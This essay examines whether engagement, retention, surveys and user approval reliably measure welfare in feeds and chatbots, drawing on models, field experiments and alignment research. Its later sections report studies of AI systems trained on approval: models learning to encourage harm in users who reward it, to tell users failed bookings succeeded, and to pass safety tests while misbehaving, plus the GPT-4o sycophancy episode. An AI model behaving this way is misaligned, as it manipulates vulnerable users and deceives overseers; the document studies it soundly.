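Even a real choice can differ from what the chooser wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that he loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If he had eaten salad instead, refilling the bowl would probably be right, but in both cases the host has seen only how much he ate.

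Inferring benefit from preference requires a version of the desire theory of welfare that counts even badly informed desires, because a viewer can't know that a clip will upset her until she has seen it.

When a feed policy keeps a viewer watching longer, that doesn't show she would choose it over another policy, even if she is well informed and has perfect self-control. Suppose a supermarket moves the milk to the far corner and the average visit lengthens from 25 minutes to 40. Shoppers still choose to come in, but nobody offered them a choice between the two layouts. Similarly, the company chooses the feed policy and the viewer chooses only between the next clip and leaving, so her behaviour shows at most that each clip seemed better than leaving.

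### A viewer with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model the crisps problem mathematically. They assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so nothing in the model depends on advertising revenue. A browser plug-in written by volunteers to help users would make the same mistakes as the platform if it could learn only from viewing data.

Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. She works through a stream of items, such as clips. Four numbers describe her situation:

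- v is the average value of an item to her reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the outside option, the value of what she would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the span, the probability after each item that she is still interested.
- p is the moreishness, the probability that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next item without deciding anything.

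While her interest lasts, she gains v − W from each item on average, and this phase lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Once her interest ends, she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to hook her. The overrun lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of those items is worth nothing to her and costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

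expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her reflective self foresees the overrun. If her expected utility would be negative, she never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Let v be 2 and W be 1. The table shows what happens as the platform changes the other two numbers.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
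| Interesting for longer | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.7 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe session length but not utility. Suppose it runs two A/B tests from the same starting point, one with content that is more moreish and one with content that stays interesting for longer. Average session length rises from 2 items to 3 in both tests, but the user's utility falls by half in the first and rises by half in the second.

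Engagement peaks at a moreishness of 2/3, where the user is no better off with the app than without it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this more generally. When only moreishness varies, sessions lengthen as it rises for as long as she is willing to open the app, so they are longest when she is indifferent between using it and staying away. Just beyond that point, she quits "cold turkey". The platform sees a series of successful tests, then abruptly loses some of its heaviest users.

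A user who foresees her lapses can therefore lose everything she gained from the app, but she can't end up worse off than if it did not exist. A user who underestimates her lapses can end up worse off. At a moreishness of 3/4, she would watch 5 items on average and lose 1 unit of utility each time she opened the app.

Moreishness is not always bad for users, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose each item's value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 2p, with W still 1 and q still 1/2. As p rises from 0 to 1/2, utility rises from 2 to 3 and sessions lengthen from 2 items to 3, so engagement is a good guide to utility over that range. If the platform keeps maximising engagement, p reaches about 0.84, sessions last more than 7 items, and utility falls to zero.

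Engagement can also mislead when the user has no impulsive self. Someone who wants to mend a tap might watch a short set of videos with v = 3 and q = 1/2, or a drawn-out series with v = 1.5 and q = 4/5. If p = 0 and W = 1, she watches 2 of the short videos for a utility of 4, or 5 episodes of the series for a utility of 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best content only if it is more moreish or holds her interest for longer with items of lower value.

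This result also implies that maximising session length is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, the average value of an item always lies within 0.05 of 2, and the best content for the user produces sessions of 2 items. The theorem then limits her loss to about 0.31, out of a utility of about 2. If p can go as high as 0.5, the limit rises to 2.25, more than all the utility she could have gained. But a session log doesn't contain p or v, so the platform can't learn from it whether the conditions hold.

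### Tempting items and enriching ones

The model of two selves concerns how long a user stays. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models which item she picks. Each option has an enrichment, its real value to the user, and a temptation, its pull on her at the moment of choice. She picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the options always include something outside the platform.

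The table uses three kinds of video and two outside options like those Anwar and colleagues discuss. The numbers are invented, with a weight of 0.25 on enrichment and 0.75 on temptation.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Exam revision | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

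Suppose she will gamble online unless the platform offers something that attracts her more. If it offers the documentary, she gambles anyway and gets 0. If it offers the science show, she watches it and gets 5. Now suppose she would otherwise revise for an exam, which is worth 9 to her. She would still leave that for the science show and get 5, but the documentary is dull enough that she would keep revising. She would choose the cat videos over either activity, so a system that learns from clicks would show them in both cases.

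The example also shows why recommending the most enriching items can fail. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. Adding options can also harm users, because a user offered both the science show and the cat videos takes the cat videos.

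Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment once the user has weighed it against her outside option. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this strategy beat recommenders that relied on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. The simulated users behaved exactly as the strategy assumes, so the simulations can't show that real people do. Another test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks.

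One finding favours engagement. When the platform's content was more enriching than the alternatives, recommenders that optimised for clicks or temptation did better for users than those that optimised for ratings or enrichment, because they kept people away from the less enriching alternatives. The value of an extra minute on the app depends on what it replaces, which the app's log does not record.

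### What engagement ranking selected on Twitter

Twitter, now X, let users choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and a chronological one. The company's randomised tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) investigated whether people also wanted to see the posts that the ranked feed showed them.

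In February 2023, 806 American users recruited for the study each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They then answered questions about each tweet, in shuffled order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

On average, participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. Political tweets in the ranked feed had much angrier authors (0.75 SD) and left readers angrier (0.37 SD). Across all tweets, those in the ranked feed also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 SD), and participants felt worse about their opponents after reading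 them.

This evidence shows that a ranking can increase time spent while barely improving how much people want the content they see. Even if the ranking improves this slightly overall, it can still show them a kind of content they would rather see less of. The evidence doesn't support the view that engagement ranking mostly gives people things they don't want.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering survey questions about twenty tweets is different from scrolling. People may also want to see tweets that do them no good. Comparing the feeds at one moment misses how the ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what they tweeted.

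### Experiments on leaving a feed or changing it

A more direct way to find out whether use benefits people is to randomise it and later ask them how they are. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, run before the 2020 US presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform being studied. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to deactivate for the first week only. Afterwards, both groups reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

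The six-week Facebook group scored 0.060 SD better than the one-week group on an index of the three answers. For Instagram the difference was 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small compared with the average improvement of 0.27 SD that Allcott and colleagues cite for psychological interventions.

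The participants had chosen to use these platforms every day, so if the argument from revealed preference is right, losing access should have made them worse off. On this measure, they did slightly better without it. A defender of the argument can reply that mood is only part of welfare, and that people may knowingly accept a slightly worse mood in return for news of their friends. People in the six-week group also knew they had given up the platform, and they earned more money, so part of the difference may not come from leaving Facebook.

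Participants in the experiment spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps on their phones. The results therefore mainly compare Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and give little evidence about the effects of less screen time. They also apply only to people who were willing to leave for $25 a week, and to individuals leaving while their friends stayed.

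Other researchers have left people on a platform and changed the feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compares the same two types of feed as Milli and colleagues did. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD but had no significant effect on subjective well-being.

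That comparison involved only about 1,200 people, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook. But it does rule out a large gain in well-being to match the gain in use.

In the same experiment, moving people onto the algorithmic feed shifted their views on current political issues in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD on an overall index, but moving people off it produced no comparable shift back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to accounts that people started following because of the algorithm and kept following afterwards. An experiment that removes a feed after years of use may therefore miss some of the effects the feed had when people first started using it.

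Both of these studies compared feeds that a company already offered. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested new ones. A browser extension altered the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Participants received either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as compassionate comments, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from reliable outlets.

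Taken together, the alternatives reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 SD. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media (0.038 SD), and the researchers found no effect on well-being.

The increase on X suggests that its own ranking was not even maximizing engagement. The mixed results make the argument from revealed preference harder to defend. Judging by time spent, a Facebook engineer would have rejected the new rankings and an engineer at X would have adopted them, while users reported worse experiences and their well-being showed no detectable change. All the effects are small, and the extension did not work on phones, where most social media use takes place.

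### Whether return visits repair the proxy

People who accept that session length is a poor reward often propose retention instead. They argue that users may stay too long on impulse but decide more calmly whether to come back, so a service that makes users worse off will lose them.

The model of two selves supports part of this reply. The earlier example, with v = 2 and q = 1/2, can include two users with different outside options. Ana's is worth 1 per item and Ben's is worth 1.5.

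| Moreishness | Average session of those who still come | Users | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When moreishness reaches 1/2, Ben leaves. The remaining users' sessions lengthen from 2.5 items to 3, so a platform that measures only those sessions records another improvement. Counting users, or adding up the items watched across all the original users, can reveal the problem, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues recommend such counts.

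At a moreishness of 1/3, however, both users still come, sessions are 25 per cent longer than at the start, and both users are worse off. Retention falls only when the loss is large enough to drive somebody away, and only if users correctly foresee what a visit will be like. The model also leaves out habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge may play a major part in overuse, and someone who opens an app out of habit hasn't made a considered decision to return.

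Pinterest put the retention reply into practice with downstream rewards, which credit a recommendation for later actions that predict return visits. Wang and colleagues tested these rewards in live trials of three to four weeks. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots raised total time in the app by 0.10 per cent. It also raised the number of "successful sessions", which include at least one action such as a save, a search or a click, by 0.36 per cent. A similar reward for saves raised the number of people active each week by about 0.1 per cent.

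At first, the penalty for images that users opened and quickly left covered every visit shorter than one second. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but measuring return visits by group over a longer period showed that less committed users had become less engaged and less likely to return. The engineers found that these users decide faster, and shortened their threshold to half a second. In a month-long test of the revised penalty, the number of active users rose among both less committed and more committed users, and people hid or reported fewer posts.

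The fall in hidden and reported posts is some evidence that people disliked less of what they saw. The other results measure only use, and longer sessions could equally mean that the content was harder to stop looking at or that it stayed interesting for longer.

### Whether surveys repair it

A platform can instead ask people how worthwhile their sessions were, and even a modest number of answers can separate cases that look identical in average session length. In both of the A/B tests described earlier, average sessions lengthened from 2 items to 3. Suppose the platform surveys a sample of users at the end of a session, and they answer accurately. In the test where content stayed interesting for longer, a session of 10 items is worth 10 on average and a session of 2 is worth 2. In the test where content became more moreish, sessions of every length are worth 1 on average, because longer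 sessions contain more overrun as well as more enjoyment.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general version. If moreishness exceeds span, there is a length beyond which longer sessions are worth less to the user. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the more moreish case, users wanted 2 items on average and watched 3. (Reducing that gap to zero would be a poor goal, since the gap is also zero for somebody who never opens the app.)

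A third test, which needs no survey, is to insert a suggested break into the feed and see who leaves. Users who are still interested will probably carry on, while those who are staying only on impulse have a chance to stop. If many people leave straight after a break, the content is probably moreish. This inference assumes that breaks affect people in this way, which the viewing data can't confirm.

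These tests use survey answers as a check on engagement. Using the answers as the reward is harder because they are scarce and may themselves reflect temptation. Anwar and colleagues assume only that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. A recommender that follows ratings can also recommend documentaries that people will never watch.

Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets according to which ones the participant had said they wanted. The new selection contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement ranking. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from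 their own side. The tie-breaking rule relied on a judgement about what was good for political life that was not in the participants' answers.

The same gap appears in the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues. Adding reliable news to people's feeds reduced partisan hostility by 0.044 SD, the largest reduction of the five alternatives, but worsened users' reported experiences by 0.068 SD. A system rewarded for better reported experiences would have removed the news. Whether removing it would have been right depends on how much weight users' slightly worse experiences deserve against a small reduction in hostility across the electorate, most of which was not surveyed.

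Even a perfect rating of an item does not show how the alternative would have compared. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes a recommender that weighs outings against the travel they require. Under one of its two rules, the system recommends a restaurant across town only if the meal is likely enough to be worth the journey. Otherwise it makes a more cautious suggestion or none. The paper tests the idea on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would have gone without the recommendation.

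## Approval as a reward: when the system can change the people who judge it

Surveys can correct a watch-time reward only if people's answers mean the same thing from one month to the next. A system that someone uses every day can change what she believes, wants and enjoys, and therefore how she answers. When the reward is her approval, the reward can rise either because the service improved or because she changed.

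Suppose a woman rates a chatbot's replies out of 10, and her average rises from 6 in January to 8 in June. The company has only those two numbers. The table adds the average she would have given the June replies in January and the average she would give the January replies in June, neither of which the company can see.

| | January replies | June replies |
|---|---|---|
| By her January standards | 6 | 5 |
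| By her June standards | 4 | 8 |

The replies got 1 point worse by her January standards and 4 points better by her June standards. In the company's records, they appear to have improved by 2 points, which is wrong by either standard.

The company could estimate the missing figures by showing her some January replies again in June, and by asking new users who resemble her as she was in January to rate the June replies. It would still have to decide which row to use. The June row seems the better guide if she has learned enough statistics to appreciate a fuller answer, but the January row seems better if months of flattery have left her unable to bear criticism.

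### When actions change the reward function

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. They add a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, Rθ(s, a, s′), which gives the value of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The transition probabilities become

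T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the situation, the person or both. If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the designers can simply choose it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such material and rates the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system stops, he reverts. Both versions of Bob rate doing nothing at 0. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories yields a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. After ten steps the total is 800, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so the system maximizes its total by converting him,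 even though he objected at the start.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is irreversible and actions have predictable effects. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average available without it, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon changes the person. This holds however much reward is lost at first, because the later gains eventually exceed the loss.

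A short horizon removes this incentive but can create others, such as an incentive to show clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. Suppose that −100 is a child's dislike of her first violin lesson and +100 is her enjoyment once she can play. Many people would approve of this influence, although the mathematics is the same as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a different story, and infer that it may not be possible to derive the right standard from the formal problem.

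### Whose standards should count

Designers who want to judge ten steps of conspiracy theories therefore have to decide which Bob to ask.

| Whose judgement counts | Value of ten exposures |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −1,000 |

If a system is rewarded according to a person's initial preferences, it gains nothing by making him easier to please, but this standard also preserves bad starting points. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he changes his mind. The system may also still change a person's preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An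 assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates every further step at −10.

The argument for using current preferences is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow this standard, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. The objection, which Bob's case illustrates, is that the system can get more reward by changing what the person wants.

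People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to go by their later preferences. A patient who resents her physiotherapy may later be grateful for it. But this standard ignores what she thought before she changed, so a system can earn reward even more easily by changing people. Converting Bob earns reward after a single step, because only the converted Bob's judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues place the usual form of RLHF close to this standard, since raters compare replies after reading them and may prefer a reply because it flattered or misled them.

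Designers could instead judge the system by the preferences the person would have developed without it. That allows for people growing up and changing their minds in the ordinary way, but it gives a tutor or a therapy chatbot no credit for improving someone's judgement beyond what would have happened anyway. It also fails to protect Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

Idealised preferences are those a person would have if she were, say, fully informed and free of bias. Like the informed version of the desire theory of welfare, they have the advantage of excluding wants that rest on factual mistakes. But nobody can observe them, so somebody has to decide what the ideal Bob would prefer. Even if that decision is right, the system might have to make the actual Bob less like the ideal one to satisfy those preferences.

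Carroll and colleagues propose a standard that avoids choosing among the selves. A policy passes only if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This rules out every policy that some version would consider harmful, but it also gives each version a veto, and in Bob's case only inaction passes.

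Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make moral judgements about which influences are acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designers know all the reward functions and can say what inaction would be. Inaction is hard to define for a chatbot, since a user without it might ask a friend, read a book or lie awake worrying. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

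### Training a model on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns when approval is its reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those ratings and collected new conversations with the updated version.

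The study used four settings. In one, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs, and approves of replies that encourage it. In another, a user asks for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The other two involved political questions and advice about trying something harmful for the first time. Within a few rounds, the therapy model was encouraging drug use and the booking model was telling users their bookings had gone through.

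Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2 per cent. The model learned to identify those users from hints in their background descriptions, encouraged their harmful plans, and behaved well with everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 20 would approve of such encouragement and 980 would not, so the model earns the most approval by encouraging only those 20.

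Williams and colleagues then ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users without good reason). The model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were vulnerable scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but in the therapy setting it made the model look safer on the tests.

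Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

These experiments show what a model can learn from approval if some users reward harm and give clues that they do. They can't show how many such users exist, because the researchers wrote the users' weakness into the simulation. The model also mostly exploited preferences that users already had. Its advice changed the user's later state only in the setting about trying something harmful. There, leaving out the risks made users more likely to act, and their good experience then raised their ratings. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, where influencing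 users should bring more reward, but the training was too unstable to produce a significant increase in harm.

Later evidence comes from real people and commercial models. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues in which several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people recruited online. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic models made users more dependent on them and less inclined to act for others' benefit. But in an experiment that *Tailored to you* also cites, few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

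### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a spring 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model was already trained on reward signals for matters such as correctness, safety and whether users liked its replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

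Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before its release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

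OpenAI launched the new model because the numbers were favourable, despite a vague unease about it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

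OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. This supports the idea that rewarding approval encourages flattery, but OpenAI did not separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes.

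The episode is a clear case of users approving of a model that its maker judged to be worse. It is not evidence that the model changed what users wanted, because the model was fully deployed for only a few days and nobody reported measuring users' preferences or welfare before and after. The users in the A/B test may have enjoyed flattery from the start. A short test would also tend to miss slow or rare harm.

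OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The testers were right this time, but the company did not say how often testers have felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine, so an outsider can't tell how much weight their unease deserves.

### What weeks of conversation do to people

Researchers have also randomly assigned people to different ways of using chatbots and followed them for weeks. The results are less alarming than those from the simulations, but several of the comparisons omit the most important alternative, not using a chatbot.

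*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one such study, run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have open-ended, personal or impersonal conversations. On average, loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. Because there was no comparison group without the chatbot, both changes could be due to the season.

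The differences between the groups were also small. In the researchers' model, people who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

These estimates adjust for how long people used ChatGPT, but the expressive voice increased that time to 6.2 minutes a day, from 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort a randomised comparison.

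Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw other people less and were more dependent on the chatbot. But Fang and colleagues did not assign the length of use, so this is only a correlation. Someone whose friends have moved away may talk to a chatbot more because she is lonely.

A larger experiment bears more directly on whether a chatbot can change what people want. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of one language model to make five versions, ranging in manner from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants talked with it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

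In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. A company that collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy warmth in the long run. Participants did not rate the warm versions as more helpful at any stage.

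The results for attachment were different. People with the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. At the end, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, after adjusting for their answers before the experiment. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

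This is good experimental evidence that repeated chatbot use can change people's demand for chatbots. It resembles a mild version of Bob's case, except that nobody trained these models to cause the change.

It is less clear whether the change was bad for people. A month with warm rather than cold versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, 95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals exclude all but small average effects. Averages can miss effects on a minority, and Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the model more over time while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. For warm versions combined with emotional conversations, they estimate one more person for every 11.

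The researchers also randomised the topic of the conversations, and it made a small difference. After a month, people who discussed emotional and personal matters had worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics, by 0.06 SD. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the political discussions helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect, but this is uncertain because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

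### Advice that people follow without feeling better

Personal advice is a good test of whether approval tracks benefit, because people can find advice persuasive, follow it and be no better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, as did 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems.

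Their well-being dipped after the conversation and then recovered. At follow-up it was no different from that of the people who had chatted about hobbies, so the trial found no lasting benefit from discussing a problem instead. It can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The follow-up may also have come too soon for career advice to help. A filter removed potentially harmful replies, so the results don't cover a chatbot that gives bad advice.

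In some studies, it is hard to say which direction would count as an improvement. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reanalyses a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers for four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. That helps someone heading into a profession she would hate, but it may be a loss for someone who had found her vocation. Because the outcome is a change in what people want, the trial faces the problem of rival standards, and measuring commitment more precisely would not solve it.

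Chatbots built for a specific purpose have done better. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot designed to reframe people's beliefs about a breakup brought a sustained reduction in distress, compared with a group that only filled in questionnaires.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested a well-being app called Flourish on 486 students at three American institutions. One group had access to the app for six weeks, with instructions to use it at least twice a week, and the other was put on a waiting list. By the end, students with the app reported more positive emotion (a difference of 0.33 SD), a steeper fall in loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

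The app's chatbot recommends activities away from the screen, such as complimenting someone, which may explain some of the social benefits. However, students on the waiting list knew they didn't have the app, and those who had it may have expected to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. Even so, the trial is evidence against any general claim that regularly talking to a chatbot makes people worse off.

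### A year with AI companions

Six weeks may be too short to detect a decline in people's social lives. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, partners or fictional characters. They surveyed 439 of the users again after an average of 12 months. The participants decided how much to use the service, so this was not a trial.

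People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those with heavier use at the second survey had lower well-being. This indirect association through continued use was small, with one standard deviation (SD) more intensive use at the start corresponding to well-being about 0.03 SD lower a year later. Apart from this, early use had no significant association with later well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link between heavier use and lower well-being.

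The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company. Their data fit that account, but they measured in-person time only in the second survey, along with the final measures of use and well-being. A person who became depressed between the surveys might have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot for comfort, which would produce the same pattern. Also, 63 per cent of the original participants did not return. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back, and statistical methods can only partly correct for such losses.

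*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by members of the same team, shows that the result depends on the kind of use. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being, while use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. People with fewer close friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot in the first place.

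### Alignment myopia

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) draw such findings together in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* to criticise how developers train chatbots. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on people's immediate preferences, with too little attention to longer-term consequences. Developers train models on people's judgements of single replies. A reply that pleases at once may do harm when repeated, but people judge it before that harm appears. Training will therefore favour some behaviour that does harm later.

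Denton and colleagues describe this tension in four parts of well-being. A chatbot can save someone mental effort today but weaken their critical thinking over time. It can help them rehearse a difficult conversation, but its constant agreement may make real people seem like hard work. It can soothe distress but foster dependence, or boost someone's confidence but gradually erode their trust in their own judgement. The paper argues that models trained to satisfy people in the moment "can end up exacerbating or enabling" these risks, though it doesn't treat training as the only cause.

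Current training can cause the harm only if it produces a distinctive behaviour, such as flattery or warmth. People must also approve of that behaviour more at first than after living with it, and it must leave them worse off than the same model would without it.

There is reasonable evidence that rewarding approval produces flattery. Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward in simulations with artificial users. OpenAI's experience involved real users, but the company made several changes at once. The evidence is stronger that early approval overstates lasting appeal, at least for warmth, because Kirk and colleagues tested this in an experiment.

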